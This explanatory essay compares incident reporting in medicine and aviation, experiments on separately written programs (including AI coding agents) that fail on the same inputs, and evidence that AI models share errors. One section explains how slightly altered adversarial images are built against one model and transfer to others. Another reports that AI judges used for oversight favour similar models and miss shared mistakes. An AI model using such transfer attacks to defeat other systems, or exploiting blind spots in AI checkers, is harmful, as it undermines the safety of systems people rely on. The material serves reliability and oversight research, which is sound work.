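Hospitals have made some progress in capturing harm. They had missed 86% of harm events in a similar study published in 2012, according to HHS OIG. Part of the improvement may come from a broader measure, because the newer study also counted events found through record reviews and patient monitoring. Those two methods found most of the captured events, so staff reporting may have improved less than the overall capture rate.

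Meanwhile, patients became hardly any safer. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022) reports that 27% of Medicare hospital patients experienced harm in October 2008 and about a quarter did in October 2018. Reporting might still have prevented some harm, since hospitals could have been treating sicker patients or using riskier treatments by 2018. But medicine has no large decline that reporting might explain, unlike aviation, where a large decline has several possible causes.

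### Narrower systems with expert readers

Defenders of incident reporting mostly accept the criticism that it pursues volume. Williams, Cooper and Carson-Stevens, replying to Macrae in *Opportunities for incident reporting*, agree that simply seeking more reports is undesirable. Their group had analysed more than 50,000 written reports from English and Welsh primary care, and they propose concentrating on particular specialties and professions. A paper summarised in Patient Safety Learning's *Learning from incidents in healthcare* (2016) instead suggests keeping most of the work local. It argues that each provider's own learning process matters more than collecting reports, since both local and national systems receive more than they can handle.

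The best-known specialist reporting system in the US is the Radiation Oncology Incident Learning System (RO-ILS), which the professional societies for radiation oncologists and medical physicists launched in 2014. Therac-25 users had first met at a conference of the physicists' society. RO-ILS operates through a Patient Safety Organization. Clinics submit incidents and near misses, and a panel of radiotherapy specialists reviews them and publishes lessons and case studies for other clinics.

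RO-ILS avoids several problems Macrae describes. Its readers know the equipment, and the clinics use similar machines and procedures, so a report from one is likely to make sense to another. A physicist who had seen the Marietta report would have known what the stripes in Yakima might mean.

It is much harder to tell whether RO-ILS has reduced injuries. Serious radiotherapy accidents are rare, and because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not measure the accident rate. To show an effect, researchers would need to count treatment errors independently of the reports, for example by measuring the doses patients actually received, and compare clinics that joined with similar clinics that did not.

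General systems have had successes too. Macrae's examples of learning from serious incidents include a 2008 national warning about hydrogen peroxide in dialysis patients' water supply. The hazard resembles the orange wire because it was specific, any dialysis unit could face it, and staff could check for it.

### AI medical devices

The FDA had authorised 950 medical devices that use machine learning by August 2024. It tracks their safety mainly through the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database, which it uses for all medical devices. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, so they must report some near misses. Facilities such as hospitals must report only deaths and serious injuries.

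*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 such devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 in MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse events involving medical devices. Two products, a system that identifies microbes from patients' samples and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app, accounted for 63% of the reports. MAUDE does not record how often people use each device, so its data can't be used to calculate failure rates or to tell whether these two products are the most dangerous.

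The reports also leave out much of what an investigator would need:

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether a health professional reported it | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The location is especially important for AI, because a model that works well on one hospital's patients may do badly on another's.

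The categories can also mislead. MAUDE listed two of the 943 events as deaths. Both involved users of the glucose meter, and neither report gave any reason to think the meter was involved. In another case, a heart analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The company traced the error to a human analyst rather than its software. Babic and colleagues treat this report as misclassified because the device did not cause the injury. But the report still seems useful for learning, because the analyst was part of the service that produced the wrong result.

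A small number of reports can be just as hard to interpret. Only two reports concerned a system for monitoring patients remotely, but both described emergency alerts that did not reach their intended recipients. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found only 215 reports about stand-alone medical software among 5.1 million from 2015 to 2019. The count may be low because such software rarely causes harm or because users rarely recognise the harm it causes.

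Even a complete report may not show whether AI was at fault. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, which used MAUDE reports up to August 2024, sorted device problems into 27 standard categories, one of which covers both conventional programs and AI systems.

The most serious gap concerns errors that no single case can reveal. Suppose a device estimates that each of 100 patients has an 80% chance of having a disease, but only 30 of them have it. The device is badly wrong about the group, but a doctor whose patient turns out to be healthy has no reason to report a malfunction, because the device allowed for a 20% chance of that. If many hospitals use the same device on similar patients, its predictions could mislead all of them without anyone filing a report, so a pool of individual incidents could easily miss this correlated failure.

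Finding it requires comparing predictions with outcomes across many patients, much as airlines search pooled flight recordings. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers update the FDA every three months on a device's performance and on significant changes to its training data or conditions of use. They also suggest labels describing the patients whose data the company used to train and test the device.

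### Which differences from aviation matter?

Lack of follow-up is the best-supported explanation for medicine's weaker results. HHS OIG measured it directly, and the Therac-25 accidents show the same problem at a manufacturer that already had the reports. In aviation, ASRS analysts alert someone who can fix the hazard, and regulators can ground an aircraft. The FDA can intervene in a comparable way when a hospital device is defective, but no equivalent body can quickly correct a confusing handover between nurses at every hospital.

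Medical harm is also harder to recognise than an error in flying. A pilot at the wrong altitude has an instrument that shows it, but patients are already ill, so an injury can look like their disease or an expected side effect. The first Therac-25 victim's oncologist initially attributed her reddened skin to her disease or a normal reaction to treatment.

Hospitals differ from one another more than airlines do, which probably makes it harder for one hospital to apply another's lessons. But similarity alone is not enough for lessons to spread in time, since the Therac-25 clinics had the same machine and still learned too late.

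Other explanations remain largely untested. Pilots, unlike doctors, share the danger with the people in their care, but nobody has shown how much this affects reporting. It is also unclear whether hospital staff would report more useful incidents if they were protected from penalties as pilots are, or if the reports went to an independent team. Macrae's proposal to collect fewer reports and investigate more of them is easier to test. A health service could introduce it at some hospitals before others, then compare the harm found in patients' records, a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report.

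## Why do separately built programs fail on the same inputs?

The Therac-20 and Therac-25 had the same software error because their manufacturer reused code. Writing each program from scratch avoids that problem, but experiments have shown that programmers who never communicate still write programs that fail on the same inputs. Many engineers in the 1980s had assumed that such programs would fail independently. Some correlated failure therefore exists before anyone pools incident data, and any effect of pooling has to be measured against it.

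### Voting among programs

Engineers protect hardware against broken parts by installing spares, but spare copies of a program don't protect against bugs, because every copy has the same ones. In 1978 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which N teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. All the versions run on every input, and a voter passes on the majority's answer, so if one of three versions is wrong, the other two outvote it.

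A majority vote among three versions goes wrong only if at least two of them fail on the same input. If each version fails independently on one input in 1,000, each of the three pairs fails together on one input in a million, so the vote goes wrong on about three inputs in a million. That is more than 300 times less often than a single version fails. If the three versions always fail together, voting is no better than using one.

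Advocates of multi-version programming relied heavily on the assumption that separately written versions fail independently. Some argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, or that testers could run two versions on a huge number of inputs and treat agreement as proof that both were right. Knight and Leveson report in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) that one advocate even suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists. Airbus had already put two separately written programs in the system that moves the A310's flaps and slats. If their outputs differ by too much, the system disconnects and the crew use backup procedures. Swedish railways used a similar pair for signalling, and turned the signals red when the programs disagreed. Both designs depend on the two programs not making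 the same mistake at the same time.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran the first large experiment to test the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write the same program in Pascal. The program had to decide whether radar echoes came from a threat that justified launching an interceptor missile. It checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and produced 241 yes-or-no results.

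The students agreed not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 randomly generated tests, because a common set could have filtered out shared faults. The programs then ran on the same million random inputs. Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, less than 1% of the total. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, the expected number would be about 127, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The excess was about 100 standard deviations. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed.

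Some pairs of programs shared far more failures than the total suggests. One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of those, although it failed on only 936 inputs overall, fewer than 1 in 1,000.

Many of the shared mistakes were about geometry. One condition required the program to tell whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point is between the other two and zero if it is at one end. More than one student remembered only one of these cases. The resulting fault made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37 of those same inputs.

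Programs can also fail together without containing the same mistake. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) studied the faults in more detail and found apparently different logical errors that caused correlated failures. They attributed this to special-case inputs that cause difficulty in several parts of the problem at once. An engineer who finds no common bug in two programs therefore can't conclude that they will fail independently.

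Avizienis and his former students objected that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults. They cited their own six-program experiment, in which identical faults were rare. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the six-program study had counted identical faults without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs. They also cited a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which used a development method close to the one Avizienis recommended and whose results were also inconsistent with independent failures.

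Other limits of the experiment are harder to dismiss. It used one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience. However, the program written by the group's most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

### Why hard inputs are enough

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already explained mathematically why separately built programs tend to fail on the same inputs. The explanation requires only that some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, so it applies even when the teams have no contact, share no textbook and copy no code.

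Suppose a very large number of teams write the program by the same process. The difficulty function θ(x) is the share of their programs that fail on input x. If 100 of 1,000 programs fail on an input, its difficulty is 0.1.

Now choose one program and one input at random. The probability of failure is the average difficulty:

P(one version fails) = E[θ]

Next choose two programs independently. On a particular input x, each fails with probability θ(x). Since the teams had no contact, both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over all inputs gives

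P(both versions fail) = E[θ²]

The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging,

P(both versions fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the probability that both versions would fail if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, so it is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. In any realistic problem some inputs are harder than others, so the two versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

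Suppose that out of a million inputs, 990,000 are so easy that no program fails on them, and one program in ten fails on each of the other 10,000. A typical program fails on a tenth of these hard inputs, which is 1,000 failures, or one input in 1,000. Two programs both fail on a hundredth of the hard inputs, which is 100 joint failures, whereas we would expect only one if their failures were independent. In the formula, (E[θ])² is 0.000001 and Var(θ) is 0.000099, and their sum, 0.0001, is the probability that both programs fail.

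The conditional failure probability in this example is 1/10, although each program fails on only 1/1,000 of all inputs. If the first program fails, the input must be one of the hard ones, and the second program fails on those a tenth of the time.

Even highly reliable programs can fail on the same inputs. How often they do depends on how unevenly failures are spread across inputs, and a program that rarely fails may do so on a few inputs that also cause many others to fail.

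Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how this affects voting. In one example, the average program failed on two inputs in 10,000, and one program in ten failed on the hardest inputs. If failures were independent, five versions would be enough to bring the system's failure probability below one in a billion, but under their model it takes seventeen. When more than half of all programs fail on an input, adding versions makes the vote more likely to be wrong. If 60% of programs get an input wrong, a vote among three gets it wrong 65% of the time, and a vote among five 68%.

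The model explains correlation better than it predicts it. Nobody can measure θ(x) for a new project without commissioning many programs, and the formula gives an average over all the pairs that teams might have written, so a particular pair could be much better or worse. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, conclude that engineers can't multiply two failure rates of one in 1,000 and claim one in a million. They have to test the pair. Showing with 99% confidence that a system fails on at most one demand in 1,000 takes about 4,600 demands without a failure. By the same rule, one in a million would take about 4.6 million, which helps explain why people wanted to assume independence.

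### Two methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every team works by the same process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if the teams deliberately use different ones, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function. If one version comes from method A and the other from method B,

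P(both versions fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, so deliberately diverse programs can, in principle, fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

To see how much this demands, return to the million inputs. Suppose that each method finds 10,000 of them hard, and that one program in ten fails on each of its method's hard inputs. A version from either method still fails 1,000 times. The number of joint failures depends on how many hard inputs the methods have in common:

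| Share of hard inputs in common | Joint failures per million inputs | Covariance, per million |
|---|---|---|
| All (in effect, the same method twice) | 100 | +99 |
| One in 10 | 10 | +9 |
| One in 100 | 1 | 0 |
| None | 0 | −1 |

Even partly different methods help, since sharing only a tenth of their hard inputs cuts joint failures to a tenth. But the methods can share only one hard input in 100 if the programs are to fail together as rarely as independent ones would. That seems unlikely when both teams have to solve the same problem. Littlewood and colleagues report a positive correlation in the data from the 27 student programs and a negative one in a rather contrived experiment with planted errors. They currently see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project.

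If development method B has different weaknesses from method A but many more of them, two versions built with A may still be a safer pair than one version from each method. Mixing methods is also not guaranteed to help in a majority vote among three versions, even when the methods are equally reliable.

Airbus used diverse software in the A320, A330 and A340. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Operators deciding whether to share incidents face a similar choice, since separation may make their systems less likely to fail together but also stops people from correcting one another's mistakes.

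### The same experiment with AI programmers

N-version programming remained rare largely because paying several teams to write the same program is expensive. AI coding agents, which write and test software from written instructions, have made extra versions cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with agents in place of students.

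Twenty-three AI models, running in five coding tools, each tried to write the program from the original specification in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, twelve produced no usable program, five produced programs that crashed and four produced programs that gave wrong answers in the 200 acceptance tests. The other 48 programs ran on a million random inputs.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
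|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which at least two failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | 127 | 115.36 |
| Average failures per million, one program | about 700 | 387.44 |
| Average failures per million, vote among three | about 40 | 130.99 |
| The same vote, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

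(The last row spreads the expected coincidences evenly over all pairs of programs and multiplies by three, because a trio contains three pairs.)

The agents' programs had 3.7 times the expected number of coincidences, compared with about ten times for the students' programs. This doesn't mean the agents' programs were less correlated, because the count includes each input only once, however many programs fail on it. Among the 13 Pascal programs alone, there were 419 coincidences, compared with 2.7 expected under independence. The Python and Rust programs also had 419 each.

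Many of the programs had identical failures. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs in which both had failed at least once. The two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 87 of 158 pairs built with different coding tools and in 81 of 146 pairs written in different programming languages. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, changing the tool or language often left the difficulty function almost unchanged.

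The agents' programs failed less often than the students', but this doesn't show that AI writes more reliable code than people do. The Shape of Code points out that later experiments with human programmers also had much lower error rates than the 1986 experiment, probably because the 1986 students were inexperienced.

### How the specification contributed

The specification is the one thing all the versions must have in common. Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared errors to weaknesses in it, but their own analysis of the faults only partly supports this.

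Most of the failures came from two conditions that ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A program should find the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be far larger. If two points are 2 units apart and the third is 0.1 units directly above their midpoint, a circle of radius 1 contains all three, but the circle through them has a radius of about 5. For a given radius between those two values, a program using the wrong circle would report that the points don't fit when they do.

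That condition was unambiguous. The specification contributed to the failures by giving every programmer the same problem, with a tempting shortcut that works for many triangles but fails for others. Eckhardt and Lee described this kind of uneven difficulty.

Two other conditions, which test whether the angle formed by three points is close enough to 180 degrees, were truly ambiguous. A programmer can measure the angle on either side, and in exact arithmetic the answer is the same. But the programs had to use a comparison function that treats nearly equal numbers as equal, so the two approaches gave different answers in borderline cases. Some programs written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed for this reason, although their reading was arguably as good as the reference program's.

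Knight and Leveson judged that none of the common faults in their experiment came from the specification, which an earlier project had used and debugged. The ambiguity found 40 years later suggests that even a carefully checked specification can have gaps. A clear but wrong specification would be worse, because every version that followed it would give the same wrong answer and the vote would be unanimous.

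### What voting still achieves

Voting reduced failures in both experiments, but correlation made it less effective. Among the student programs, a vote among three cut average failures roughly 17-fold, but it would have cut them several hundredfold if the programs had failed independently. Among the agents' programs, a vote among three cut average failures by two-thirds.

Ron and colleagues tested all 17,296 possible trios of the 48 programs, and 11,844 of them never failed. But 27 of the programs were flawless, and 10,296 of the trios contained at least two of these, enough to always win the vote. In the other 7,000 trios, at least two members had faults, and only 1,548 of those trios got through the million inputs without a failure.

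Voting was most useful when it protected against a bad program. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst trio failed 419 times. Someone who had to pick one of the 48 programs without knowing which were flawless would gain a lot from that protection. Voting could not remove the other 419 failures because too many programs shared them.

One problem from 1986 can't show how agents behave in general. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) covered 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three styles of instruction. The study excluded problems that were too easy or too hard to reveal differences, as well as programs that failed three basic tests.

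The average remaining program solved a problem completely 88% of the time. Voting among three programs raised this to 90%, and voting among five raised it to 91%. These gains were only 43% and 44% of what would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the versions came from the same model, the share fell to 27% for three versions and 24% for five. Varying the language helped a little, and varying the instructions hardly helped at all, even when they asked for an unconventional solution.

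Nogueira and colleagues calculated their independence baseline as if every test of a problem were equally hard, so some of the correlation they found must come from some tests being harder than others, as in the Eckhardt-Lee model. But voting helped less when the versions came from one model than when they came from different models, even though the problems were the same. Uneven difficulty alone probably can't explain that, so each model seems to have its own weaknesses, some of which can be avoided by combining models.

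Failures coincided even more on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. On one problem, many programs used a slow method where a fast one existed, and they ran out of time on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault. This pattern is bad for safety because a backup is most likely to be needed in unusual and extreme conditions.

The strongest pair of models solved 97% of problems by voting, while the better of the two solved 98% alone. An engineer who knows which version is best may therefore get better results by using it alone. The models tested were mostly small or older, and newer ones might produce a different result. But they would have to fail on different inputs from one another, which fewer errors overall would not guarantee.

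## Do AI models trained on similar data make the same mistakes?

AI models often make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them. On one leaderboard, when two language models (the kind of system behind chatbots) both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. Shared training data is a plausible cause, because a model gets its behaviour from data and not from a programmer's instructions. But its effect is hard to separate from that of other causes. For example, some inputs are harder than others, which makes even separately written programs fail together.

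### How shared data could produce shared errors

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Suppose two companies train models to recognise obstacles on the road, and both take most of their examples from the same public collection of pictures.

Training data shared by two driving models may have gaps. If the data include no overturned lorries, neither model has been trained to recognise one, and both may steer a vehicle towards one. They won't necessarily make the same error, because the data don't determine how a model responds to something unlike anything it was trained on.

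Wrong labels affect models more uniformly. If labellers consistently marked wheelchair users as cyclists, both models will learn to do the same and may expect wheelchair users to move faster than they do. This error would count as correct on a test set from the same collection, because the test labels would contain it too.

Data can also contain a pattern that usually gives the right answer for the wrong reason. If nearly every pedestrian in the training pictures is on a crossing, a model can do well by detecting stripes on the road. Two models trained on these pictures would then both tend to miss someone crossing elsewhere.

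Finally, companies train models on text or labels that other models produced. The new model learns the old one's errors along with its correct answers. Repeated copying can also remove rare cases. Suppose one example in 1,000 shows a particular hazard. If a model generates 1,000 new examples, each with the same 1-in-1,000 chance of showing the hazard, there is a 37% chance that none of them does. In that case, a model trained only on those examples would never learn about the hazard. *Culture in the Code* (2026) recounts work by Shumailov and colleagues, who demonstrated this progressive loss and called it model collapse.

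*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports errors that fit these mechanisms. Four language models gave 12,000 answers about the world's writing systems, and all four leaned the same way on the same features. For example, they did not split between overstating and understating how far scripts represent sounds. The paper attributes this to the text that such models have in common, but it infers that cause from the pattern of errors and did not test it by training models on different text.

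### Why an attack on one model often works on another

An adversarial input is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model get it wrong. An attacker with a copy of an image model can calculate how each pixel affects the output, then shift every pixel slightly in the direction that makes an error more likely. The altered image often causes errors in other models too, including ones the attacker has never had access to.

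An attack on one model carries over to another to the extent that the two rely on the same patterns. As a simplified example, suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of +1 or −1 and adds the results to get a score for "stop sign". An attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score. No single change is visible, but together they lower the score by 100. If the altered image is then given to a second classifier whose weights match the first one's on 75% of the pixels, 7,500 of the shifts lower its score and 2,500 raise it, for a net fall of 50. If the second classifier's weights are unrelated to the first one's, about half of the shifts go each way and they roughly cancel out.

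AI models trained on similar data are likely to make some of the same mistakes, because they probably learn many of the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that many of the patterns that mislead image classifiers are real regularities that people can't see. They altered images slightly so that a network mistook them for another class, labelled them with that class, and trained a new network on these images alone. The labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network classified ordinary images far better than chance. The alterations must therefore have contained information that predicts the class, and other networks trained on similar images will probably learn it too.

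An attacker can deliberately create a common cause of failure. Two models that rarely fail together on ordinary inputs could still fail together on inputs designed to defeat them.

### Experiments that changed the data

To find out whether shared data causes shared errors, researchers have to vary the data and keep everything else the same. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Picking on the Same Person*. They trained small models to make different predictions about the same people, such as whether someone had a job or health insurance. In one arm, all the models learned from the same records, while in the other, each model learned from a non-overlapping set from the same source.

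They measured joint failure as a ratio:

(share of people on whom every model fails) ÷ (share expected if the models failed independently)

If two models both fail on 3% of people when independence predicts 1%, the ratio is 3.

Models that shared records generally had a higher ratio than models with separate records, although their individual error rates were almost the same. The gap in the ratio closed as the training sets grew. Two large samples from one population contain nearly the same information, so models trained on them end up alike even if no record appears in both. Companies that want their systems to differ would probably need different sources of data, not just different records.

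Sharing a base model had mixed effects. Developers often adapt a large general-purpose model, called a foundation model, to a particular task. Bommasani and colleagues compared image models adapted from the foundation model CLIP with models trained from scratch. The task was to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. The models trained from scratch failed on the same people more often than the CLIP-based models did, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that the models trained from scratch had learned the quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP had already learned from a much larger and more varied collection. If so, a shared component can reduce correlated failures when it makes systems less dependent on a narrow shared dataset.

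For both images and text, joint failures exceeded the expected number by more when developers left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a final layer than when they retrained the whole model.

Other experiments also suggest that different data make errors less alike. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, studied 82 image models. They compared a standard model with others of similar accuracy and counted the images that only one of the two got right. That number was lowest when the models differed only in their random starting values. It rose with different settings, designs and training objectives, and was highest with different training datasets. Combining two models with accuracies of 76.5% and 75.5% gave an accuracy of 83.4%. However, the pairs that disagreed most tended to differ in their training objective as well as their data,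 so the data alone can't explain the results.

*Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora* (2022) found the same tendency in language models. Models trained on different text were about equally accurate but differed more in which inputs they got right. Combining them brought no significant extra benefit, though, so less correlated errors don't guarantee a better combined system.

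Models trained on the same data can still have only weakly correlated errors. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), who work for insurers, trained several types of model on the same 2,000 images. Models of the same type had strongly correlated errors, but the errors of convolutional networks, which are designed for images, were only weakly correlated with those of the other types. Correlations were more widespread among language models adapted to the same financial news, and Li and colleagues attribute this to the models' similar architecture.

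### How often language models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards, Stanford University's Helm and one from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For each pair of models, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer to the questions they both got wrong.

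| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Wrong options per question | 3 | 2 to 9, usually 9 |
| Matches expected from random choice | 33% | 13% |
| Matches observed, average pair | 60% | 42% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 97.5% | 100% |

Models from the same company matched more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. These estimates account for the models' accuracy. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they matched about 13 points more often on Helm and 5 on Hugging Face.

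Using different suppliers therefore does not guarantee different errors. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement on a specialised test. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

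### Models that check other models

Shared errors are especially harmful when one model is supposed to catch another's mistakes, because the checker is then a backup. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this arrangement. They measured similarity as

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

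Subtracting chance agreement is necessary because accurate models often agree just by being right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions. A score of zero means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would.

Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. One Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, but on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjustment for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that this could happen because a judge that makes the same mistake as another model will mark the wrong answer as right.

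Similarity also limits what one model can learn from another. When Goel and colleagues trained larger models on smaller models' answers, the larger models generally improved more if the two had made different mistakes beforehand.

Goel and colleagues then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and found that similarity was higher in the more accurate groups. They compared only models from different developers, to reduce the effect of companies training one of their models on another's output. They did not establish what causes the trend. If it continues, people will find it harder to spot the remaining errors and will rely more on AI checkers, which will share more of those errors.

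### When every model is wrong

Studies of pairs of models can't show how often a larger group fails together. The co-failure rate measures this as the share of questions that every model in the group gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured the rate in June 2026 for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 open-ended mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model that Chen fitted to the correlations between all 2,211 pairs predicted only 2.3%.

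Pairwise correlations can't determine the co-failure rate of three or more systems. Consider two sets of three systems, each facing 100 occasions:

| Occasions on which | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| All three systems fail | 2 | 0 |
| Exactly two fail | 0 | 6 (2 for each pair) |
| Exactly one fails | 24 (8 for each system) | 18 (6 for each system) |
| None fails | 74 | 76 |
| **Any given system fails** | **10** | **10** |
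| **Any given pair fails together** | **2** | **2** |

In both sets, every system fails 10 times and every pair fails together twice, so all the pairwise correlations are equal. But all three systems fail together twice in the first set and never in the second. A formula that uses only the pairwise figures would give the same answer for both sets.

Chen also explains why predictions from pairs tend to be too low for large groups. Suppose that some questions defeat every model, and that the models fail independently on the rest. Then

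P(all m models fail) = π + (1 − π) × αᵐ

where π is the share of questions that defeat every model, and α is each model's failure rate on the others. If π is 5% and α is 20%, a single model fails on 24% of questions, three models all fail on 5.8%, and ten all fail on 5.0%. Adding more models cannot bring the rate below 5%. Chen's data have this shape. A simplified prediction from the average pairwise correlation was accurate for two models but about 2.5 times too low for all 67.

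No voting scheme can pick a correct answer that none of the models gave, so on these problems no vote could be right more than 94.8% of the time. The best single model was right 83.6% of the time. In principle, combining the models could do better, but that would require knowing which model to trust on each question. Chen tested several automatic ways of choosing on a smaller group of models, and they gave almost no improvement.

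Multiple-choice tests can hide failures that all models share. When 79 graduate-level science questions were asked in multiple-choice form, at least one model got each question right. When the models had to write their own answers, they all got the same ten questions wrong (12.7%). Lucky guesses probably explain much of this difference. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, the chance that they would all get a given question wrong would be about one in three million. Few safety-critical systems choose from a short list that contains the right answer, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often they would all fail.

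The mathematics result is based on only 17 joint failures, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. A few mistakes in the answer key or the automatic grading would also noticeably affect it, and Chen had already replaced an earlier grader that mis-scored long answers. But joint failures also appeared in programming, where 18 models all failed on 5 of 63 hard problems.

### How much agreement should we expect?

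Random choice is a poor baseline if some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and models that miss it choose them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. Two independent models that both miss it would then choose the same option 54% of the time (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01). That is close to the 60% that Kim and colleagues observed on Helm, and far above the one-third expected from random choice.

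In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise the broader objection that every claim of excess agreement depends on a baseline for how often independent models would agree. A simple baseline lets models differ in ability but treats all questions as equally hard. When the researchers also let difficulty vary between questions, the excess agreement on Helm almost disappeared, but some remained on Hugging Face.

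They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any correlation by treating whatever the models have in common as a property of the questions. The choice of models also matters, because if nearly all the models in a study are alike, a question they all miss will look hard even if a different kind of model would answer it easily.

For this reason, the Helm result doesn't show that those models are independent. They differed mainly in overall accuracy, which left too little variety to tell whether they failed together because they shared weaknesses or because the questions were hard. The Hugging Face models formed two clusters that did not correspond to overall accuracy or to particular subjects. The clusters corresponded more closely to the models' developers and families, and Jo and colleagues conclude that some of the excess agreement among these models is real.

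*The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared forecasts of 568 events by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research had typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But each error was the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome was the same for every model. Two forecasters who knew nothing and gave every event a chance of almost exactly 50% would therefore have almost perfectly correlated errors. So some of the 0.77 must come from events that were hard to predict.

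The objection does not change the raw counts. If 67 models are all wrong on the same 5% of questions, someone who consults all of them gets no right answer to those questions, whatever the reason. But the reason matters for choosing a remedy, because more varied training data could remove a shared blind spot but might do little for an input that is hard for any system.

Comparisons between models that answered the same questions are also fairly reliable. In the experiment by Bommasani and colleagues, the models with shared and separate records faced the same tasks and had nearly the same error rates, so task difficulty can't easily explain the gap. Nor can it easily explain the higher agreement between models from the same company, since all the pairs on a leaderboard answered the same questions.

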